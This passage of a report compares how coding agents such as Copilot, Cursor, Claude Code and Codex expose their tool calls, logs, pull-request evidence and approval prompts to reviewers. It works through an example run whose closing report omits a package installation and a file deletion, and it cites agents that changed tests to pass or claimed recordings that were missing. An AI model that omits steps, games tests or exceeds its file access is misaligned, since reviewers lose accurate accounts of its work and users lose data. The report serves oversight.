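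- `chat.agent.thinkingStyle` puts the model's reasoning into a small scrolling panel that the developer can enlarge.
- `chat.subagents.useRichRendering` is on, so each subagent opens in its own editor tab and its activity doesn't appear in full in the main chat.
- `chat.checkpoints.showFileChanges` is off. Turning it on adds a summary of changed files at the end of each request.

At the "Detailed" level of Cursor's main display setting, Conversation Density, file edits and terminal commands appear directly in the chat. File reads and searches fold into a line such as "Explored 7 tools" at every level. When a user reported this as a bug in *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*, a staff member answered that it was the current design. From version 3.14, Cursor also folds a whole turn under a line that begins "Worked for" as soon as the developer sends a follow-up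 message, regardless of Conversation Density.

| Information | Copilot in VS Code (August to November 2026) | Cursor (March to November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | Group shown; details expandable | Count shown; details expandable |
| Searches | Group shown; details expandable | Count shown; details expandable |
| Shell commands | Group shown; command expandable | Shown at "Detailed"; otherwise grouped |
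| Command and test output | Expandable in the chat | Expandable in version 2.6.11 |
| Diffs | File list shown; changed lines visible in the opened file | Shown in the diff view; in the chat at "Detailed" |
| Reasoning text | Partly shown in a scrolling panel | In blocks that open and close |
| Subagent activity | Expandable in a separate tab | Not covered in Cursor's agent guide |

In Cursor from version 3.14, everything in the right-hand column except the diff view moves behind one more click once the turn folds.

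The Claude Code extension has no column because Anthropic's documentation covers the chat panel's harness but not how the panel groups each kind of call. Because of the two-version problem, a key that opens a detailed view in the terminal program may not do anything in the panel.

### The vendors' reasons, tried on the date bug

When Cursor introduced compact chats, it said developers could "read threads more quickly without losing important context". In *Work history auto-collapse (v 3.14+)*, Adnan_Boz objected to Cursor folding finished turns. A staff member replied that the change was deliberate because agents now do more work and work for longer, and Cursor wants to make their output easier to review, with the earlier work "just one click away". Microsoft's VS Code collapses terminal calls "to reduce visual noise", according to a copy of its release notes on the coding platform CoCalc.

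Cursor's "Detailed" level does rather well on the date bug. It folds away eight of the fourteen calls, all reads and searches, and leaves six in view: the two edits, the two test runs, the installation and the deletion. These six include all four calls that changed something, so a developer who reads only the visible lines would notice `freezegun` and `/tmp/invoices.csv`, which the diff and the work report both omit.

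Cursor sorts tool calls by kind and folds reads into an "Explored" line, which works because reading is usually harmless. The sorting fails for calls to outside services through MCP. In the thread *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*, a staff member first said that these calls get their own rows, then corrected this to say that in version 3.10.20 they fold into the "Explored" line too. If an agent posted a message to the team's Slack through MCP, the call would be in a group whose name suggests that the agent only looked around.

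The "Worked for" fold is harder to defend in this example. If the developer's next message is "now update the README", the fold hides the installation and the deletion along with the harmless calls. All of them are one click away, as Cursor's staff say, but the closing message gives the developer no reason to click. Adnan_Boz's own objection is about memory, since a developer is still using the recent part of a conversation while writing the next request.

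The March complaint about commands concerns what users can see during a run. In *Uncompacting agent command execution*, a user argued that people who can't see command output can't step in when the agent goes round in circles. A record that is one click away after the run doesn't help with that. This hardly matters for a run as short as the date fix, but when an agent has run the same failing test nine times, seeing "1 failed" on screen each time is what would make a developer press Stop. In *Commands being executed are being hidden by default*, another user worried that a wrong security setting could also go unnoticed when commands are hidden.

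Not all developers want more on the screen. In *Add option to collapse code suggestions*, a Cursor user asked to fold long blocks of code in the chat, because finding one file meant scrolling past several others. In *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat*, a user complained that Cursor had hidden one very relevant change. Both users want to choose what the chat shows, so their requests are compatible.

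Some products also show the results of an agent's work, such as pictures and plans, separately from its steps. VS Code has an experimental artifacts panel, off by default in August 2026, that gathers images from tool results under "Screenshots" and files with "plan" in their names under "Plans". Cursor's agent can take screenshots of a running application and build canvases, which are interactive pages of tables, charts and diffs. VS Code's advice, as of November 2026, is to use browser tools when a task has an observable result in a web interface.

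The invoice importer doesn't have one. If it did, a screenshot with "3 April" in the right place would be good evidence that the fix works for that invoice. It would be better evidence than the closing message because it comes from the running program, not from the model's account of it. But it couldn't show that the agent had installed a package to get its test to pass. A plan written before the work started couldn't show that either, unless the agent had already decided to do it. Pictures of results are most useful for checking whether the code works, which isn't one of the six questions about reconstructing a run.

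### Records behind the chat

VS Code has a session log, but a developer has to turn it on in advance. VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*, as of 13 November 2026, describes a panel, still in preview, that lists a session's events in order with their times. Expanding a tool call shows its input and output, and the developer can group events by subagent or export the session to a file. For Copilot sessions, the setting is `chat.agentHost.agentDebugLog.enabled`. "Capture is not retroactive", so a developer who turns it on after a problem appears won't find the earlier run in the log.

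Claude Code, by contrast, writes its log by default. Without the debug log, a Copilot user depends on the saved conversation, and restoring a checkpoint removes part of it. In August 2026, VS Code also copied Copilot session data to the developer's GitHub account by default. The setting's description doesn't specify whether this includes tool results.

Cursor keeps past conversations and builds a search index for them on the developer's machine. A developer could search for `freezegun` to quickly find the run that installed it, if the index covers commands as well as messages.

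### Editors and terminals compared

An editor can show a change in place in the file, with the surrounding code and the developer's usual colouring and error markers, whereas a terminal diff usually prints a few lines of context. In Cursor's Agents Window, the developer can jump from a line in the diff to the same line in the file and correct it by hand. An editor also displays images and web pages next to the chat, and VS Code's debug panel draws a chart of which agent handed work to which subagent.

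A terminal is better at showing one complete list. Claude Code's transcript mode puts all fourteen calls on one screen with their output. Cursor's Conversation Density has no level that opens every group, so the developer has to click through them. The closest options in VS Code are the debug log and the `off` setting for grouping, which separates the calls. This advantage comes from design choices, since Microsoft or Cursor could add a key that expands everything. A text terminal, however, would struggle to show a web page.

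Developers can also run a terminal agent inside an editor, because every one of these editors includes a terminal. Someone who runs Claude Code in VS Code's terminal panel can see the installation and the deletion in transcript mode. The Source Control view shows the changed line in `dates.py` and the new test, whichever tool the agent used to write them.

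## What cloud agents attach to a pull request

The reviewer of a cloud agent's pull request may be a colleague who never saw the original request. Warp, which makes a terminal program with built-in agents, says in its guide *Share agent context in GitHub PRs* that such a reviewer needs the prompt, the plan, the commands, the results of any checks, and the decisions that a person still has to make, as well as the diff. It tells developers to include a link to the agent's session in the pull request. GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor attach some of this information automatically, although reviewers can't always open it.

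### The standard parts of a pull request

A pull request on GitHub has a title, a description, a list of commits, a diff and usually some checks. Checks are tests and other programs that the project runs automatically on each proposed change, which is called continuous integration (CI). When the agent writes the description, it is reporting on its own work, and the description can be wrong in the same ways as a closing message.

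In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with New GitHub Agents Tab*, David Ramel describes trying Copilot's cloud agent on a small ticket-tracking website in January 2026. He asked for an automatic check and a clearer README. According to the agent's summary, it had changed only two files, a security scan had found no vulnerabilities and a code review had found no issues. Ramel read the diff in Visual Studio, and it does contain two files. The diff can't confirm the scan or the review, because neither changes any files. His account then moves to the merge and doesn't mention checking the session log, where a reviewer would expect a record of the scan and the review.

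The website had no tests, so the agent's new check installs the required packages and runs `node --check app.js`, which looks for syntax errors in one file. GitHub's machines run the command, so a green tick doesn't depend on the model's account of its work. But the agent chose the command, and a website can be badly broken without a syntax error.

Tests that the agent writes have a similar weakness. An agent that misunderstands the request can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass. Anthropic is therefore too generous in a help page example where a cloud session writes both a feature and its tests, and the developer is told to have confidence in the result "because the tests pass".

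CI is much better at catching differences between machines. If a cloud agent fixed the date bug but installed `freezegun` only in its own sandbox, its tests would pass there. CI runs on a different machine and installs only the packages the project lists, so the new test would fail on the pull request before anyone merged it. With a terminal agent, that failure might first appear on a colleague's laptop.

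Passing checks on a pull request can also hide several earlier failed attempts. Cursor's cloud agents try to repair failing checks on the pull requests they create, and according to Cursor's *Capabilities* they stop after ten follow-ups on one pull request. A reviewer can look at the earlier commits to see whether the agent changed a test to suit the code.

### One Copilot change from task to commit

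Suppose a developer gives the date bug to Copilot's cloud agent instead of a terminal agent. Copilot runs the tests and pushes its commits to a branch. The last commit message might look like this:

```
Fix swapped day and month in parse_date

Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log>
Co-authored-by: <name and email of the developer>
```

Copilot is the commit's author, and the commit message names the person who started the task as co-author. A reviewer who later runs `git blame`, which lists who last changed each line of a file, will see Copilot's name next to the changed line in `dates.py` and can find out from the commit message whom to ask.

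Copilot's commits also carry a cryptographic signature, and GitHub marks them as "Verified". The signature is good evidence that a commit came from Copilot and hasn't been altered since, but not that the code works.

On 20 March 2026, GitHub added the Agent-Logs-Url trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message that programs can read easily. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link for understanding a change during code review or tracing it later in an audit.

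Putting a link to the log in each commit is better than putting one link in the description, because several runs can contribute to one pull request, for example when a reviewer asks for a change. Each link leads to the log for its commit, so the reviewer can tell which run produced which line. Anyone who copies the project also gets the links in the commit messages, even without visiting the pull request page.

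### Reading the Copilot log

GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says the session log shows Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the project, make changes and check its work. The log page also shows the session's length and token usage. Developers can send follow-up instructions from the prompt box under the log while the agent works, so the request that produced the final code may differ from the one that started the task.

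A developer can also read the log in a terminal with GitHub's own command-line program, `gh`, from version 2.80.0. GitHub gives this example for pull request 123 in a project called `monalisa/bookstore`:

```
gh agent-task view --repo monalisa/bookstore 123
```

That command prints information about the session. Adding `--log` prints the log, and adding `--follow` as well streams it while the agent is still working. GitHub labels these commands a public preview, so they may change. For a long run, text in a terminal is more practical than a web page because the developer can save it or search it for a file name with ordinary tools.

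In VS Code, the GitHub Pull Requests extension has a "View Session" button that opens the log. In Microsoft's Visual Studio, Ramel reviewed the pull request with the ordinary diff viewer. That viewer shows the same changed lines, but the reviewer has to go back to the commit message to find the log.

Cloud sessions are shared by default with anyone who has access to the project on GitHub. On a public project, that presumably means almost anyone, which would explain how *AgentLogs* could collect its sessions. Local Copilot sessions, such as those from VS Code, are private until the developer shares them.

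GitHub isn't entirely clear about how much of a Copilot session a colleague can see. It promises "full session logs" in the March announcement, but its sharing instructions mention only the prompts, responses and file changes. If colleagues can't see command output, they could learn that Copilot ran the tests but not how many passed, though the person who started the task could check for them.

The person who started a cloud session can archive it, which removes it from their list, but can't delete it. This keeps the session available for an audit, but it also leaves any password the agent printed exposed in the record. If a developer stops a run halfway, GitHub keeps the commits that Copilot has already pushed. The branch may have no closing message, in which case the log is the only account of what the agent was trying to do.

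### Terminal citations in Codex

OpenAI took a different approach when it launched Codex as a cloud agent in May 2025. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), it promised "verifiable evidence of its actions through citations of terminal logs and test outputs". Each citation connects a sentence in the agent's closing message to the exact lines that support it.

OpenAI's published instructions for codex-1, the model that ran Codex at launch, define two citation formats. A file citation contains a path and line numbers. A terminal citation contains an identifier for a piece of terminal output and line numbers within it. For a pull request, the model was to cite files in the summary of its changes and terminal output in the section on testing.

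In the date example, the closing message would include "The date tests pass" with a reference to the line "10 passed" in the output of call 13. OpenAI's launch images show such output in a black terminal panel laid over the diff. A reviewer could check the claim in seconds, without searching through fourteen calls. Such a reference improves on a plain work report because the harness stored the output when the command ran, and the model can't rewrite it afterwards.

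However, the model chooses what to cite. Each citation supports a sentence in the closing message, so a step that the message leaves out gets no citation. OpenAI's claim that citations let users "trace each step taken during task completion" therefore goes too far. The work report for the date bug doesn't mention the failed test run in call 9 or the deleted file in call 14, so a reviewer who clicked every citation still wouldn't learn about either. For those steps, the reviewer would have to rely on the terminal logs, which OpenAI listed separately as something users could check.

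The instructions required the model to put citations in its final response and "not the body of the PR message". A colleague who reads only the pull request on GitHub therefore doesn't see the citations that the developer who started the task sees in Codex.

It is harder to establish whether Codex still provides the citations. In an addendum to a system card (a safety report on a model) published the same day, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained Codex to produce them. Codex could stop doing so if OpenAI changed the model's training or instructions, and both documents cover only codex-1. They are therefore weak evidence of what Codex does in late 2026, though good evidence for May 2025. Developers can check their own accounts by giving Codex a small task and seeing whether the test results in its closing message link to terminal output.

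### Claude Code in the cloud

Claude Code's cloud sessions start with a fresh copy of the project on a virtual machine. When the agent reaches a stopping point, it pushes a branch, and the developer can read the diff in the browser before deciding whether to open a pull request. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, clicking "Create PR" produces a pull request with a generated title and description, so the developer may not have written any of either.

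The diff view can leave out changes that the agent hasn't pushed yet. It also ignores any rules the project has set for displaying diffs, such as a filter that turns a binary document into readable text, so the same change may look different in `git diff` on a developer's laptop.

Claude Code adds a link to the session on claude.ai to commits and pull requests from these sessions. The link appears unless someone removes it, since Anthropic describes the setting `attribution.sessionUrl` as a way to omit it. Whether the link opens depends on who clicks it. The rules in Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* vary by type of account:

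- On Team and Enterprise accounts, a session is either private or visible to the whole organization on claude.ai. Claude Code also checks by default that the viewer has access to the project on GitHub.
- On Pro and Max accounts, a session is either private or visible to every logged-in user of claude.ai. The check for access to the project is off by default, and Anthropic warns that a session may contain private code and credentials.

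These rules work badly for open-source projects. If an employee sends a fix to an outside project from a company account, the maintainers get a link they can't open because they aren't members of the company's organization. An employee using a personal account could make the session public, but that would also expose any secrets in it.

A shared session shows its state when someone opens the link and doesn't update while they read. The owner can permanently delete a session, which Copilot doesn't allow. The commit then still contains the link, but it no longer works.

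The owner can read the run more easily by copying the cloud session into the terminal with `claude --teleport`. The copy includes the full conversation history, so the owner can presumably open it in transcript mode and expand every call. Teleporting requires the same claude.ai account, so a reviewer can't use it on a colleague's session. From version 2.1.122, developers can also find a terminal session again from the address of the pull request it created with `gh pr create`. This too mainly helps the person who ran the agent, because the session's log is on that person's machine.

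With the auto-fix option, Claude Code watches the pull request and responds to failed checks and review comments. It may reply in comment threads under the developer's own GitHub account, with a label that identifies Claude Code as the writer. A reviewer who misses the label could think the developer wrote the reply. Copilot's commits avoid this confusion because they name the agent as the author.

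Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a security proxy that all outbound internet traffic passes through. The proxy keeps an audit trail, outside the session, of the host names requested during that session. This could help show what a run changed outside the project, but it records only where the agent connected, not what it sent. Calls to outside services through MCP connectors travel through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's network, so the trail probably wouldn't include a Slack message the agent posted that way.

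### Screenshots and recordings

Cursor gives each cloud agent a virtual machine with a full desktop, so the agent can start the program it is building, click through it in a browser and record what happens. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* says that the resulting pull requests come with videos, screenshots and logs so that reviewers can check the changes quickly. Warp's cloud agents also attach screenshots and videos automatically whenever a run opens or updates a pull request, according to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*.

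A video attached to the pull request is useful evidence for a change to a web page, because a reviewer can watch a new menu open, for example, without downloading the branch and running the program.

But the agent decides what to record, and a video of a successful attempt doesn't show the failures before it. Cursor also attaches references to logs, which are more like OpenAI's citations, and the agent selects those too.

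Cursor can optionally embed images in GitHub pull request descriptions. GitHub's image system needs public URLs, so Cursor uses long, unguessable ones, but anyone who has the URL can open the image without logging in. A team that builds hospital software might prefer to leave this setting off if its test data resembles real patient data.

Attachments don't always arrive. In *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reported that the agent took screenshots and videos and saved them in the expected folder, but that they never appeared on the pull request, whichever setting the user chose. Another post in the same thread lists about four ways in which attachments went wrong on Cursor's website:

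- The agent claimed to have made a recording that appeared nowhere.
- The message contained a raw code tag where the recording should have been.
- The links were broken.
- The message contained only the name of the video file.

These are a few users' experiences, and Cursor may have fixed the faults since. They still matter to reviewers, who can't treat a description of a recording as evidence if the recording is missing.

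Cursor also marks its agents' commits. In *Cannot disable Cursor Cloud commit attribution*, a user complained that they couldn't turn the mark off. The forum merged the replies into a thread about disabling "Cursor as Co-Author", which suggests that Cursor lists its agent as co-author, the reverse of Copilot's arrangement. The user saw the missing setting as a bug, but reviewers can rely more on a mark that nobody can remove.

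### Visibility from the pull request

The table applies the four visibility levels to a reviewer who starts from the pull request and didn't run the agent. "Shown" means visible on the pull request page, and "expandable" means reachable by following a link.

| Information | Copilot cloud agent (since March 2026) | Codex in the cloud (May 2025) | Claude Code in the cloud (2026) | Cursor cloud agents (undated guide) |
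|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff, description, CI results | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Link to the session log | In every commit message | Not covered in the launch post | In commits and pull requests, unless someone turns it off | Log references attached |
| Commands and test output | Expandable; possibly incomplete for colleagues | Cited in Codex, not in the description | Expandable if the owner shares the session | Partly expandable through the log references |
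| Screenshots and recordings | Not covered in the session guide | Not covered in the launch post | Not covered in the cloud guides | Attached; shown in the description if the team allows it |
| Who can open the log | Anyone with access to the project | Not covered in the launch post | The owner, and others after the owner shares it | The owner and team admins, through Cursor's diagnostics server |
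| Deletion of the log | Not possible | Not covered in the launch post | Possible for the owner | Not covered in the guide |

The access rule in the last column comes from the description of Cursor Cloud MCP, a diagnostics server that lets agents fetch details of earlier runs. Team members who aren't admins can fetch only their own runs through it, but Cursor might still let them read a colleague's run on its website.

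### From a suspicious line to the command that tested it

Suppose Copilot has fixed the date bug with the same fourteen calls, and a colleague is reviewing the pull request. She stops at this line in `dates.py`:

```
day, month, year = text.split("/")
```

The company has one American supplier, whose invoices put the month first. She wants to know whether the agent tested the line with one of those invoices. The description contains only "The date tests pass", so she goes looking for the command:

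1. She opens the list of commits and finds the one that changed `dates.py`. Copilot is the author and her colleague is the co-author.
2. She follows the Agent-Logs-Url line in the commit message to the session log.
3. She finds the edit to `dates.py`, which is call 10, and continues to the next test run after it, which is call 13. The run in call 9 doesn't count, because it came before the fix.
4. She reads the command, `pytest test_dates.py`, and the output, "10 passed".

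If the web page doesn't include the output, she can try `gh agent-task view` with `--log` and search for `pytest`.

The log doesn't settle her question, but it shows that the agent ran only the tests in one file and never ran the importer, so no complete invoice went through the new code. She then opens `test_dates.py` and sees that all ten tests put the day first. She can now write a comment asking for a test with the American supplier's format. If she had seen only the diff and the green tick, she might have assumed that somebody had already checked it.

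This takes a few minutes. A reviewer with twenty pull requests to read probably does it only for lines that look wrong.

### Where the path breaks

Some commits have no link to a log. Copilot's commits from before 20 March 2026 don't have the `Agent-Logs-Url` line, and a developer who uses Claude Code in the cloud may have removed its link. People also add their own commits to an agent's branch, and these have no log. If the colleague had corrected `dates.py` by hand after the run, the last commit to touch the line would be his.

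An agent other than the one that opened the pull request may also have written the line. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that a reviewer's comment such as "@codex fix the P1 issue" starts a new cloud task, which can push a fix to the same branch. The session that opened the pull request won't contain that change. The reviewer has to match the commit to the run that produced it, which is easier when every commit links to its run than when the only link is in the description.

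A reviewer may also lack access to the session. On Copilot, anyone who can read the project can open the session. With Claude Code, the owner must have shared it. A reviewer who asks for access months after the run may find that the owner has left the company or deleted the session.

Squashing can remove the link to the agent's logs. Many projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it, to keep the project's history short. GitHub promises the Agent-Logs-Url line on the commits that Copilot makes, but the combined commit includes it only if the person merging keeps it in the message. If that person replaces the message with one short sentence, `git blame` leads to a commit with no link. The reviewer can usually still find the original commits on the pull request's page, since the title of a squashed commit normally includes the pull request's number. Someone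 who has only a copy of the code and no access to GitHub can't do this. In Ramel's example the merge preserved the agent's commits, so the problem didn't arise.

The last gap is the work that happens before the agent starts. A remote machine needs the project's packages, and a setup script usually installs them. Claude Code runs that script before the agent launches. When Codex launched, its harness also disabled internet access after setup, before starting the model. The agent couldn't have downloaded `freezegun`, so a developer would have had to add it to the setup. OpenAI began to allow internet access during tasks in June 2025, but a developer who keeps it off still has to install everything beforehand. This is safer, but it also means that the installation isn't one of the model's tool calls.

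OpenAI describes a container cache that saves the state of a cloud machine and reuses it to speed up later tasks, so the commands that set up the machine for a Codex task may have run during an earlier one. In Claude Code, a failed setup script doesn't always stop the session, so the agent may start work on a machine where a package is missing and then find its own way around the problem.

Cursor has the clearest separate record of setup. Its diagnostics server can fetch the raw setup logs and a list of events that shows whether setup started, finished or failed. The list also includes failed logins to MCP servers, after which the run continues without those servers' tools. Copilot's sessions run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which normally keeps a log of each job, so a reviewer could look for the setup there.

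If the setup had installed `freezegun` in the date example, the pull request would show a failing check with an error about a missing package. The reviewer would search the session log for an installation command and find only test runs, the last of which passed.

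## What approval prompts tell the developer

An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, and the agent waits for the developer's answer. Session logs, diffs and pull requests help the developer only after the action. A recorded "yes" shows who approved the action, but it is less clear that the developer knew what the action would do, because that depends on what the prompt showed.

### An edit and a command at the prompt

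When Claude Code asks to edit a file, the prompt shows a diff. The harness makes the edit itself, so it can work out the new text beforehand. At call 10 in the date example, the developer would see the old and new lines of `dates.py`, and approving the edit would make exactly that change.

The harness passes a shell command to the operating system as text and usually can't know what the command will do until it has run, so the approval prompt shows the command's text. Anthropic's documentation, as of 25 November 2026, includes an example for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a widely used shell) and contains a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command and a question asking whether to proceed.

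The model probably writes the description of the command in an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that checks commands in auto mode never sees these descriptions or the agent's other prose, because they might sway it toward a bad decision. A developer at a prompt sees the description before the command text. The description helps with long commands, but it is the agent's own account of the command, written before the command runs.

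*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a harder prompt from Codex. ("YOLO" is developers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts.) The developer had told Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word with `sed -i` and then searches the file for both the old and the new word. A diff of the result would have two short lines. To approve the script, the developer had to read three commands and some error handling. The prompt also offered an option to allow `sed -i` on any file without asking again.

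### What each answer allows

The `npm test` prompt offers four answers:

- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs it and saves a rule. The asterisk stands for any further text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with extra options.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and lets the classifier decide about later calls in the session.
- "No" refuses it.

A lasting approval for a Bash command goes into a settings file in the project and applies to all future sessions there. A lasting approval for file edits ends with the session. A developer working quickly might not notice this difference.

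The settings file is also a record, and it can outlast the session log. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from, so a developer can see that Claude Code may run `npm test` without asking, even if the log of the session in which they allowed it is gone.

Some prompts offer only a one-time "yes". Anthropic's principle is to offer lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. If the agent joins several commands in one line, a lasting approval saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five.

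On most prompts the developer can add a comment by pressing Tab on "Yes" or "No". The model receives a comment on "Yes" after the command's result. It receives a comment on "No" as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working, whereas in the main conversation a "No" without a comment stops the turn. These comments seem likely to end up in the session log with the rest of the conversation. If they do, they are probably the best evidence of what the developer was thinking.

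Developers can also approve actions by accident. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

### Six dimensions of approval design

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found some form of runtime approval in 15. They compare the designs along six dimensions. The examples below include Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which are terminal agents, and Cognition's cloud agent, Devin.

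| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| What the developer approves | Claude Code: a command or an edit. Devin: a plan, and later a pull request. Codex and Gemini CLI: access beyond the agent's current limits |
| How much one answer covers | Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Cursor: one command by default. Copilot CLI can also take one approval for a whole session |
| What triggers the prompt | Gemini CLI in restricted mode: every action. Codex: leaving the sandbox. Cursor: actions it estimates to be risky |
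| Which answers are possible | Claude Code and Copilot CLI: allow, refuse, or allow and remember. Devin: approve with comments. Cursor's settings for administrators: allow, warn, demand a further check, or refuse |
| How the product reduces prompts | Claude Code: "always allow". Codex: no prompts inside the sandbox. Devin: one approval for the plan. Copilot CLI's YOLO mode and Cursor's Auto-Run: no prompts |
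| What the prompt shows | Claude Code: the command's text, or a diff for edits. Gemini CLI: an explanation of the risk when the agent asks for wider access. Devin: a plan or a diff |

The two most informative displays, diffs and plans, appear when the developer is asked to approve an edit or a plan. Most prompts in these products are for single commands, and these usually show the developer one line of text. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers get the least information from the most common kind of prompt.

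How much a developer can learn from seeing a prompt depends on what triggers it. In Codex, commands inside the sandbox run without asking, so a prompt means that an action needs more access than usual. In Claude Code's manual mode, a harmless test run and a dangerous deletion both produce a prompt. Claude Code also has a sandbox, and Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut prompts by 84%.

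Parts of the comparison are incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues describe Claude Code's default mode as prompting on every action, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026, reads run without a prompt even in manual mode. Wang and colleagues also report that none of the 21 products had a model check each action against what the user wanted. That was already doubtful in April 2026, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had announced a classifier in March that comes close to this. The comparison relied on public documents, and one researcher classified most of the material alone, with spot checks by a second.

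### Commands that don't reveal their effects

One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied concerns the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs the Python program in the file `setup.py`. Projects traditionally give this name to their installation script. The prompt shows the file's name but not its contents, so it looks the same whether the program prints a version number or deletes a folder. A developer who approves the prompt allows whatever code the file contains to run.

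Build commands have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhong and colleagues give `cargo build` as an example, which compiles a project written in the Rust programming language. The command can run scripts from the project's dependencies (other people's code that the project uses), and those scripts can read or change any file the developer can. To know what the command will do, the developer would have to read the dependencies too, which almost nobody does before a routine build.

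The date example's six prompts in manual mode contain varying amounts of information:

| Call | What the prompt shows | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The command that installs `freezegun` | Which other packages come with it, and which scripts run during installation |
| 9 | `pytest test_dates.py` | Which files or services the tests touch |
| 10, 11 | The changed lines | Whether the change is right for every invoice |
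| 13 | `pytest test_dates.py` | The same as for call 9, though the agent has since changed both the code and the tests |
| 14 | The command that deletes `/tmp/invoices.csv` | What is in the file and whether anyone needs it |

For the two edits, the developer doesn't know whether the code is correct, which is what code review normally checks. For the commands, the developer doesn't know what will happen on the machine. Call 14 is the clearest of the four because the command contains the full path. A developer who recognises the file can make a good decision, but one who doesn't would have to open it first.

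Calls 9 and 13 have identical text but run different code. If the developer answers "don't ask again" at call 9, call 13 runs without a prompt. That is harmless here because the developer saw diffs of both edits made between the calls. But a saved rule matches the text of a command, and what the command does can change whenever somebody changes the files it uses.

A classifier only partly solves this problem. According to Anthropic, if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier takes the program's contents into account, which a tired person at a prompt might not do. But it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not their results. If `setup.py` was already in the project and the agent only read it, the classifier would have little more information than the developer. Anthropic has since given it some extra context, such as the state of the Git repository,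 so this may no longer apply to every command.

### Approval in 290 reports of misused file access

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or could have done so. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a vulnerability database. Claude Code was the agent in 97 reports and Codex in 61. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

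User review of actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt appeared but didn't contain enough information. At least six reports involve both. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, and many reports have several causes.

So prompts that never appeared were involved more than twice as often as prompts that said too little. Zhong and colleagues think the two are connected because frequent, uninformative prompts push users to allow everything. This is plausible, and some of the reports describe it, but complaints can't establish how often it happens. They also can't establish how risky auto-approval is, since nobody knows how many auto-approved sessions went well and produced no report. Another weakness is that the team labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and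 reviewed its work.

The study has better evidence on what happens when nobody understood an action in advance. Among the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project, which the project's Git diff doesn't show. Where the reports made clear whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never (the figures are rounded). The users who never noticed are in the study only because security researchers reported their cases, so the real share may be higher. In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, some or all of the loss was permanent.

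Zhong and colleagues propose showing developers the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their research system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk. Commands run without a prompt, but their changes go into a holding area. At the end, the developer gets a list of files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed and decides whether to keep the changes. If a command tries to read a sensitive file, the developer sees a prompt with the file's name and decides whether to allow that one access. For the date bug, the list should include the deleted `/tmp/invoices.csv` and the new files in the home folder while the developer can still reject those changes.

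On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS covers only files, so if an agent posted a message to Slack, the message would go out at once.

### What an approval rate can't show

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which might reflect a change in users' habits or only in who still sees prompts.

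Anthropic considers a 97% approval rate so high that many users must be approving prompts by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish that. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate. A developer who refuses 30 at random has the same rate but, on average, catches only about one of the prompts that should be refused.

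The approval rate also leaves out every call that ran without a prompt. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or used the mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. As of June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written their own allow rule for Bash. When a developer saves a rule for `npm test`, those routine approvals no longer count, so their approval rate falls even though they are no more careful than before.

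Refusals are ambiguous too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach.

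Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence than the approval rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not that it concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

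The testers weren't working on their own code or machines, so they had less to lose than developers at work, and the figure for developers could be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the start. If the same decline happens in ordinary work, a "yes" late in a long session is weak evidence that the developer considered the command.

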